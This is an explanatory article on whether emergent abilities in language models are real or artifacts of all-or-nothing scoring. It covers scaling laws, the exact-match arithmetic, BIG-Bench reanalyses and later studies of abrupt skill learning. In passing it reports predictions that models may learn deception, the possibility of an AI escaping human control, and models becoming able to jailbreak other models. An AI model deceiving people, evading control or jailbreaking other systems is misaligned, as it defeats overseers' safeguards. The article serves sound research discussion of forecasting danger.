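# Do smooth metrics rule out sudden AI danger? Emergent abilities, log-loss and all-or-nothing outcomes

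## What is an emergent ability, and why did it raise fears of sudden danger?

An emergent ability is one that larger language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have and smaller ones lack. The term spread in 2022, after researchers at Google and elsewhere had collected dozens of tests on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did well, often with an abrupt rise between the two. People concerned about the dangers of AI took this as a warning, because if skill at arithmetic could appear without notice as models grew, skill at hacking or deception might too. A well-known reply from 2023 attributes the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring that hid smooth progress. How reassuring this is depends on what improved smoothly, because a model's skill at predicting text, its success at tasks and the harm it causes in the world need not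 change together.

### Predicting text, and measuring how well

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce writing, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model by running it over huge amounts of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. They don't program in the rules of addition or French grammar. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains that developers specify only the structure of the network and the training method, then test the result to find out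 what it can do.

Log-loss is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Log-loss is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. Suppose a model gave the next three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the log-loss is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of log-loss, here e^1.39, or 4. A model that always split its probability equally among four tokens, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity.

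Log-loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and measured their log-loss on text kept out of training. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its log-loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

log-loss ≈ (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

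The exponent is small, so log-loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by about 0.95. In the three-token example, log-loss would fall from 1.39 to about 1.32 and perplexity from 4 to about 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training data and for computing power, and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Such formulas are called scaling laws. Later researchers revised how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the same rule of thumb, that each doubling of model size or data cuts the loss by a few percent. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why log-loss should follow a power law.

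Scaling laws let a developer estimate, before paying to train a much larger model, how well it will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned in their 2020 paper on scaling laws that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared this to economic growth, where the smooth rise of the total doesn't show which particular technologies are behind it.

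### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its standard name and defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". Most of the evidence came from few-shot prompting, in which a tester gives the model a few solved examples and a new question in its input, without training it further.

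One example is a set of arithmetic problems: adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, released in 2020, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores began to climb steeply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, with the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores began to climb at about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters.

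Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when it was given a single solved example, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla. The GPT-3 team suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a different architecture at a comparable size. But a new architecture turned out not to be needed, because Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, beat chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 training operations.

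As CSET points out, the definition that Wei and colleagues give, taken literally, doesn't require an ability to be sudden or surprising. A skill that improved a little with every increase in size could satisfy it. Wei and colleagues add both elements in the rest of their paper. They describe performance that stays near random up to a critical scale and then rises well above random, and they argue that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo named these two properties sharpness and unpredictability.

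Sharpness and unpredictability don't always occur together. Water freezes sharply, but at a known temperature. A skill can grow gradually through a series of models and still surprise its developers because nobody thought to test for it. If an ability emerges sharply, there are few or no models between a harmless one and a capable one; if it emerges unpredictably, nobody knows in advance which model will be the capable one. Arithmetic in GPT-3 seemed to have both properties, while Word in Context is mainly evidence of unpredictability.

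Emergent abilities appear suddenly as scale increases, not necessarily over time. The horizontal axis in these graphs is logarithmic, so a short step along it may be a tenfold increase in computation. The scale at which an ability appears can also differ between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, and they suggest better training data as one likely reason. Training a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. A model size that seems safely below the threshold for an ability may therefore stop being safe when training methods improve.

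### How the finding became a warning

The safety argument is slightly older than the standard definition. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) predicted that new behaviours would appear routinely as models grew, some of them quite suddenly. He gave hacking as an example of an ability that could allow new kinds of misuse "without sufficient time to respond". He also thought that the increasing use of human ratings in training would make deceiving people more rewarding for models, and that better planning and more awareness of their surroundings would make deception more feasible. Institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology, he added, so even change that seems slow can be too fast for them.

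Steinhardt's *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (January 2022) started from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that changes in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. Uranium is a standard illustration because a small amount does nothing dramatic, but enough of it packed densely enough sustains a chain reaction. Two weeks later, in *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), Steinhardt used a thought experiment to argue that unfamiliar abilities could bring unfamiliar kinds of failure.

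*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest version of the argument from that period. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues considered these jumps consistent with the scaling laws, because any single task accounts for a tiny share of everything a model predicts. Performance on one task can therefore change fast while the average barely moves, much as daily weather is harder to forecast than the average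 for a season.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws make a large training run look like a sound investment, which encourages developers to build models whose particular abilities they cannot foresee. They also argued that because a model accepts any input, some of its abilities stay unknown until someone happens to ask for them. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss anything. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that harmful abilities might likewise appear only at large scale and be hard to anticipate.

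This was an argument by analogy. Ganguli and colleagues described their own examples as "relatively anodyne capabilities", and the cases that Wei and colleagues collected, such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, were no more alarming. The evidence supported only the claim that, if developers had failed to foresee three-digit addition, they had little reason to be confident that they would foresee something worse. Wei and colleagues made the same argument in a short passage on "emergent risks", which said that future models might show behaviours such as inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content.

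By the following spring, emergence had gone from a technical finding about test scores to one of the reasons given for a public demand for a pause. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted to step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". They also cited propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation, and they offered no argument about how abilities change with scale.

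### Danger thresholds, and three levels of measurement

The fear behind these warnings is that a developer will unknowingly cross a danger threshold, a level of capability beyond which a specified serious harm becomes likely. AI companies now include similar ideas in their safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which a model, without countermeasures, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such policies by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, lists thresholds of this kind in most of them. Such a threshold can be a line that people draw across a gradually rising risk, like a speed limit. A small increase in capability would bring a large increase in danger only if the system's behaviour itself changed at the threshold, as uranium's does at critical mass.

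To ask whether progress towards such a threshold is smooth, one has to say what is being measured, and there are three levels at which to measure it:

- **Log-loss:** how much probability the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a large body of text.
- **Success on a task:** how often the model adds two numbers correctly, say, or finds and exploits a flaw in a test program.
- **An event in the world:** whether, for instance, an intruder using the model actually gets into a hospital's network and copies its records.

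Success on a task can rise sharply while log-loss falls smoothly. Under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters lowers log-loss by about 18%. Over the same range, GPT-3's success at three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%. Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity, and the curve looked much the same as it did against training computation. Scores stayed near the level of guessing for a long stretch, then climbed.

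Real-world effects can also rise more abruptly than task performance. CSET observes that a model that can almost perform a task is often not much more useful than one that cannot perform it at all, so gradual improvement may change nothing in practice until the last errors disappear. But a sudden gain in ability can also have little real-world effect. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report found that models can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that it remains uncertain how much this adds to the real risk of biological or chemical attack, since anyone who tries to make such a weapon still faces practical barriers.

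The levels also differ in how easy they are to observe. Developers get log-loss automatically from every training run, but to measure task success, someone has to think of a test and build it. Nobody can measure a serious harm by letting it happen, and the substitutes are slow. CSET describes a trial by the RAND Corporation in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. The trial took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and carry out, and the model did not seem to help. The best data are therefore about log-loss, the level furthest from the harm.

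### The dispute

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nonlinear or discontinuous scoring creates the apparent jumps, and that continuous metrics show smooth, predictable progress. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which directly addresses the open letter's phrase, Schaeffer said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." His co-author Sanmi Koyejo told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the transition is much more predictable than people acknowledge. The science committee of the US House of Representatives went further, writing that statistical analysis had "debunked" the paper by Wei and colleagues. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites experiments in which sharp transitions persist under continuous metrics. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*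 (2025), the philosopher Havlík considers the dispute over metrics irrelevant because, in his view, the abilities arise from the interaction of a network's simple parts, as other emergent phenomena in nature do. Another objection is that even if the curves are smooth, they don't settle the question of danger, because some harms, such as an AI system's escape from human control, either happen or do not.

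## How can smooth progress in log-loss look like a sudden jump?

Suppose a test asks for an answer of 50 tokens and gives a mark only if every token is right. A model that gets 80% of its tokens right will almost never earn the mark, and neither will one that gets 90% right, so a tester who looks only at the marks will see no progress between the two. Schaeffer and colleagues used this effect to explain how the choice of metric can produce the apparent jumps. They expressed the idea in a short mathematical model and tested it on GPT-3, on published results for other language models, and on image-processing networks.

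### From log-loss to an exact-match score

The model assumes that log-loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has this form, with α = −0.076. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a power law for illustration, but other smooth declines would also work.

The next step turns loss into p, the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the penalty −ln p is the same for every token, then

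p = exp(−loss)

With a loss of 0.1, for example, the model picks the correct token about 90% of the time.

An exact-match score is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. If success on one token is independent of success on the others, the chance of getting all n tokens right is p multiplied by itself n times:

exact-match success = p^n = exp(−n × loss)

A continuous metric gives partial credit, so that small improvements in the output move it a little. Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside additions and deletions, each token has a chance 1 − p of being wrong, so the expected number of errors is

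edit distance ≈ n(1 − exp(−loss))

For small losses this is close to n × loss. Halving the loss therefore roughly halves the errors, whereas exact-match success depends on the loss exponentially. For a 50-token answer, the formulas give:

| Log-loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Exact-match success | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.9% | 0.005% | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.7% | 4.8 |
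| 0.05 | 95.1% | 8.2% | 2.4 |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 61% | 0.5 |

As the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, exact-match success rises from 0.7% to 61%, while the expected number of errors falls from about 4.8 to 0.5. Reducing the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 earlier on removes more than four errors, about as many as all the later reductions in the table, yet it raises exact-match success by less than one percentage point. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly.

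Longer answers delay the rise. To reach 50% exact-match success, a model needs a loss of about 0.14 per token on a five-token answer and about 0.014 on a 50-token answer. But going from 1% to 50% takes the same 6.6-fold fall in loss at any length. A longer answer therefore moves the curve to the right on the usual logarithmic axis without making it steeper. The steepness depends on how fast the loss falls as models grow.

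The loss on a task has to fall very fast to produce the jumps observed. If the loss on arithmetic fell as slowly as in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, cutting it to a tenth would take a model about ten trillion times larger. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check. The 13-billion-parameter model's exact-match score of 8% corresponds to a total loss of 2.5 over the whole answer, and the 175-billion-parameter model's score of 80% corresponds to 0.22. By this estimate, the loss on those answers fell elevenfold, while the loss on text in general fell by about 18%. Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws as a reason to expect smooth progress, but those laws describe an average over all kinds of text. Their model shows how a falling loss on addition becomes a jump in scores, but not why that loss fell so much faster than the average.

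### Small tests and missing models

Exact-match success never reaches zero in this mathematical model, so the metric alone doesn't explain why small language models appeared to have no ability at all. Schaeffer and colleagues also point to the size of the tests. A 100-question test can detect a success rate below 1% only by luck. In the 50-token example, a model with a loss of 0.1 has about an even chance of getting every question wrong on such a test. At a loss of 0.2, the test would need about 22,000 questions for one correct answer to be expected. On tests with fewer than 100 questions, both models are likely to score zero, which hides the difference between them.

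Large gaps in size between the tested models can also make gradual progress look sudden. In March 2023, OpenAI offered outside researchers four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest had about 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. If the success rate rises gradually somewhere between those two sizes, a graph of the four models shows a flat line and then a jump.

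Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, concedes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that a model with one extra parameter would hardly go from guessing to 90% accuracy, and that a series of models with small enough differences in size might show a smooth curve. But developers don't build such a series. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, roughly eightfold steps. Wei also replotted one of the arithmetic graphs with a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

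### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

The suspicion about metrics predates the 2023 paper. As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, the team behind BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, had noticed that accuracy could jump while log-loss did not. CSET points out that Wei and colleagues had themselves warned in 2022 that all-or-nothing scores "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". Schaeffer and colleagues then turned the suspicion into testable predictions.

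They began with arithmetic, the best-known case. They gave the GPT-3 models two solved examples and then asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, and performance improved smoothly with model size, so the difference could only come from the scoring.

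A test with many more questions showed that the small models did have some ability, since every model scored above chance, even on exact match. Exact-match success also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This is better evidence for the p^n model than the rescoring, because it confirms a prediction about the same scores that had seemed to jump. But there were only four model sizes, so the claim that progress was "smooth" rests on four points that lay on a plausible curve.

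Edit distance also counts how many tokens must change, which can differ from how close a number is to the right answer. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) gives the example of 100 + 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But if each digit is one token, 376 and 978 are both one edit away from the correct 378, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600. Wei considers any such partial credit arbitrary, since someone who asks what 15 + 23 is wants 38 and has no use for 37.

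### Searching BIG-Bench for jumps

GPT-3 could have been a special case, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to BIG-Bench, a set of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine. Jumps that come from the models should appear under every reasonable way of scoring a task, while jumps that come from the metrics should appear mostly under a few.

To search for jumps, the researchers used a score that divides the total change in performance across a family of models by the typical change from one size to the next. Suppose performance rises by 10 points at each of five steps. The total is 50, the typical step is 10, and the score is 5. If it rises by 1 point at each of four steps and then by 50, the total is 54, the typical step is 1, and the score is 54. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence by this measure. (The article by Stanford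 HAI gives the count as 4 of 29 metrics, but the paper uses 39 throughout.)

A high score only suggests a jump, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. These abilities appeared under only four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of them. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The 92% would be stronger evidence if the paper also reported how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics, because a very common metric would account for most of the jumps even if the scoring didn't cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps don't show up under the other metrics.

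Multiple-choice grade can create a jump even when the answer is a single token. If a model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.45 to 0.55 in a two-option question, its grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score changes continuously instead. For a two-option question, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, which here falls from about 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better). On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grade, their Brier scores showed no jump. But a grade averaged over hundreds of questions can only jump if many questions flip at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

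Partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve either. BLEU measures how much a text overlaps with a reference text by scoring matching runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplying the results. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly scores zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a related measure fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%.

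BIG-Bench also has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably look like emergence by chance. The paper counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million).

### Making jumps in vision models

Miranda explained in a 2024 interview that when the team switched from harsh metrics to soft ones in language, the jumps vanished. The last set of experiments did the reverse in computer vision, where hardly anyone had claimed to see emergent abilities. The team switched from soft metrics to harsh ones to see whether jumps would appear.

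One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. As the networks grew, the average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly. But when the researchers instead measured the share of images with error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed, for some cutoffs, to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images. In other experiments, networks classified handwritten characters or digits, and their accuracy on single images rose gradually with size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network got every image in a group of up to five right, the improvement looked like a jump, especially with few model sizes on the graph. The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. A network that classifies 60% of images correctly gets five out of five about 8% of the time, and one that classifies 90% correctly does so about 59% of the time.

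These experiments show that scoring alone can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. They cannot show that scoring caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some jumps may be genuine emergent abilities while others come from the metric. Several of the models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, were private, so the team could not rescore their outputs.

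### Errors are not independent

The formula p^n assumes that the model has the same probability p of getting each token right, independently of the other tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is not true, and in an appendix that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false". They defend the formula as an approximation that produces curves of the right shape.

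The assumption causes little error for a single question. Log-loss is based on the probability the model gives each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. Multiplying those probabilities gives the exact chance that the model, sampling from its own probabilities, writes the whole answer correctly. The larger error comes from averaging over questions. Suppose a model has a total loss of almost 0 on half the questions in a test and 10 on the other half. The average is 5, so the formula gives an exact-match score of 0.7%. The actual score is 50%, because the model gets nearly all the easy questions right. When a test mixes easy and hard questions in this way, scores start to rise earlier and climb more gradually than the formula implies.

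Later studies of long outputs differ on whether the formula overestimates or underestimates success. The formula predicts that a model with a 1% error rate per token gets a 100-token answer right only 37% of the time, and that its success rate falls exponentially with length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that real models do better because most errors occur at a small number of key tokens, which grows more slowly than the output, and because models sometimes correct themselves partway through.

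*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on repetitive tasks with a single correct output. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, then fell to zero faster than exponentially. Earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones, so mistakes became more likely along the sequence. The effect at each step was small, with fitted values from 1.003 to 1.10 on a scale where 1 means independent errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, in which small correlated errors build up in the network's internal calculations and the model outputs a wrong token once their combined size crosses a threshold.

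Both findings concern output length for a given model, so they don't directly contradict the smooth curves across model sizes. But they do affect forecasts that use p^n. If one error makes later errors more likely, a model's success on a long task could go from rare to routine over a narrower range of improvement than the formula allows. If errors are concentrated at a few key tokens, success will come earlier than the formula predicts.

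### Explaining a jump and predicting one

Schaeffer and colleagues knew where the jumps were before they looked for smooth metrics. CSET treats this as the main unresolved question, because a metric that explains a jump in models already tested may not predict one in models not yet built. In Quanta Magazine, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, notes that the Schaeffer paper gives no way to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said.

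In principle, a developer could forecast a larger model's exact-match success by measuring the loss on a task's correct answers in a series of small models, extending the trend, and converting the result into a success rate. In the 50-token example, someone who saw expected errors fall from 9.1 to 4.8 to 2.4 could reasonably expect them to drop below one soon, even though exact-match success had only reached 8%. Log-loss or edit distance would then serve as a surrogate metric, an easily tracked measure used in place of the outcome one cares about.

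Wei agreed that such a surrogate would be very valuable, but hadn't seen substantial evidence that anyone could use one to predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. The 2022 paper had already shown log-loss improving in small models whose scores were stuck near the level of guessing, but this hadn't made it possible to predict when the scores would rise. Wei noted that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half as much.

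Wei also disputed that every task has a smooth surrogate metric, because some abilities seemed to jump even on continuous metrics. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic made the same argument in Quanta Magazine.

### "We should be able to see it coming"

Public accounts of the paper drew a much broader conclusion. Stanford HAI said people need not worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Schaeffer himself was more careful, saying that people should be able to see AGI coming but that it might still have huge consequences.

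Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, extends the argument to dangerous abilities in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). He describes how his young children tried to trick him during hide-and-seek, but his daughter whispered her instructions so loudly that he heard every word. Ng expects AI to get better at deception as gradually as children do, leaving "plenty of time to spot issues in advance", provided that people keep monitoring AI systems and trying to provoke harmful behaviour in them.

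Some people worried about AI risk also welcomed the result. Matthew Barnett, who shared the paper on the forum LessWrong in May 2023, thought that if abilities are predictable, researchers can forecast when dangerous ones will arrive, and that this strengthened the case for building many more tests. He also saw the result as some evidence against the idea that understanding is discontinuous, with important abilities suddenly coming together at some level. He understood that idea to be one of the main intuitions behind "foom", a scenario in which an AI system's power grows explosively.

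Forecasting AGI or a serious danger from smooth curves for arithmetic requires several more premises. One is that the curves stay smooth in models larger than any yet tested. Xia "Ben" Hu of Rice University doubted this in Quanta Magazine, arguing that larger models will inevitably use knowledge from other tasks and other models.

Another premise is that someone has a suitable continuous metric before the ability appears. Sums are unusually easy to score this way because each has a known answer that a tester can mark digit by digit. CSET contrasts this with the RAND trial on biological attacks. Some easily measured score might reveal at what scale a future model would start to help significantly, but finding that score would not be straightforward. Windows on Theory makes the broader point that, for many real tasks, people may not know how to break the work into simpler, predictable parts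 until they have solved it.

Even with a good metric, forecasters must know what score a task requires. In the 50-token example they do, because the length of the answer determines how loss converts to success. For breaking into a company's network, nobody knows how many steps have to go right or how many mistakes an intruder can recover from. At the same loss of 0.01 per token, the formula gives 90% success on an answer of 10 tokens, 61% on one of 50, and 0.7% on one of 500. Someone who predicted the loss correctly but thought a 50-token task took 500 tokens would expect the model to fail almost every time, when it would actually succeed 61% of the time.

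Somebody also has to be monitoring the ability, as Ng says explicitly, but people can only monitor abilities they have thought of. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on LessWrong, argues that there are probably many dangerous abilities nobody is tracking, and gives a talent for hypnotising people as a deliberately strange example. A more concrete example in the post is that models became decent at "jailbreaking" other models (getting them to ignore their safety restrictions) without being explicitly trained to do it.

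An event can be predictable and still happen suddenly. Ng illustrates the metric explanation with a ten-digit combination lock. As the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily, the chance of getting all ten appears to jump. Someone who could count the correct digits would have a useful warning, but a lock with nine correct digits is still shut, and its owner cares whether it opens. Exact match is the right metric for the lock, unless a thief can make repeated attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this when they write that the best metric depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies of whether human judgement has thresholds.

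CSET describes competitions in which Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict, with real money at stake, how well language models would do on particular tests. The forecasts made in 2021 for 2022 were far too low, but those made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate.

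## Do some abilities appear abruptly even on continuous measures?

On some tests, continuous metrics don't show small models improving long before they pass, though they should if all-or-nothing scoring caused every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models from scratch. On two large exams, accuracy and two continuous metrics all stayed at the level of guessing until log-loss fell past a certain value. Other researchers have since seen individual skills appear within a short stretch of training, also on continuous measures.

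### Flat on three metrics

Du and colleagues tested models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same design and the same mix of English and Chinese training text. They plotted the models' scores on 12 sets of questions against log-loss instead of model size. Models with the same log-loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, which covered skills such as reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose steadily from the start. Scores on the other four stayed flat until log-loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

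To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability the model gave to the correct option, stayed flat for as long as accuracy did. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, so lower is better. It improved early on, but only to about 0.75, which is what a model scores if it spreads its probability evenly. A model can improve that much without learning anything about the questions. For example, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and it can halve that by spreading its probability evenly.

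Du and colleagues use the same point against earlier evidence for smooth progress. Schaeffer and colleagues had found no jump in the Brier scores of Google's LaMDA models on four BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues suspect that those scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models didn't reflect the ability. Another team had found that models gave steadily more probability to the correct options on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the probability of the incorrect options rose too, and the two separated only towards the end of training, so a continuous metric can be smooth because it measures something other than the ability.

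The size of the test doesn't explain the flat stretch on MMLU. With 14,042 questions, a guesser's score typically varies by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a two-point gain would have been visible. The multiple-choice format is a more plausible explanation, since a model may be able to produce the right answer before it can pick the matching letter. But Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading exam with a similar format, rose from the start, and they attribute the difference to difficulty. They scored GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice, only by exact match, so the evidence from continuous metrics rests on two multiple-choice exams.

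Past the tipping point, scores rose gradually rather than jumping. The start of the rise would still have been hard to forecast, because weaker models' scores on these exams were flat, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability of the correct option.

### Skills that arrive within a thousand steps

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied much simpler skills in finer detail. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed in their random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting parameters.

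Each test measured the probability the model gave to the correct next token of a short text, which is a continuous measure. One text was a string of digits followed by the same string with its last digit missing. Others asked the model to continue a numbered list, or to work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. On a given text, the probability stayed very small for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing depended on the random seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the digits, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

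Each jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, in the digit task, one head attended to the previous token and another to the digit the model had to copy.

To test whether these patterns produced the skill, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy saved before the jump and replaced one head's attention pattern with its pattern from the next copy. They did this for each head separately, then simultaneously replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the correct token. This recovered most of the difference between the two copies. The older copy could already do the rest of the computation once its attention was on the right positions.

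The researchers chose the 16 heads on the same text they used to show the effect, which makes the effect look stronger. But when they repeated the search on other texts in the copying task, the top heads overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance.

An experiment on an artificial task suggests why such learning is sudden. A small network had to produce 16 bits, each determined by whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the output, so a nearly right solution barely lowers the loss. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned which input bits determined another output. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the network's attention towards the right bits from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

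All the language models in the study had under a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary. Performance on different texts for the same task also jumped at different times, so average performance over many texts would rise more gradually than performance on any one of them.

### The same training, with different results

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) had already studied the role of chance. They trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks able to handle the longer sums, others mostly failing, and few in between. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

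A graph with one run per size can therefore mislead by showing either a smooth trend or a jump. On a counting task, with the same data and settings, some seeds gave a nearly straight line across sizes and others gave a sharp jump. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jumps are real for each individual series of models, while the probability of success changes smoothly. There was, however, an abrupt change with size on the addition task, where no run with fewer than three layers learned to handle longer numbers but some runs with three layers did, well before most runs succeeded.

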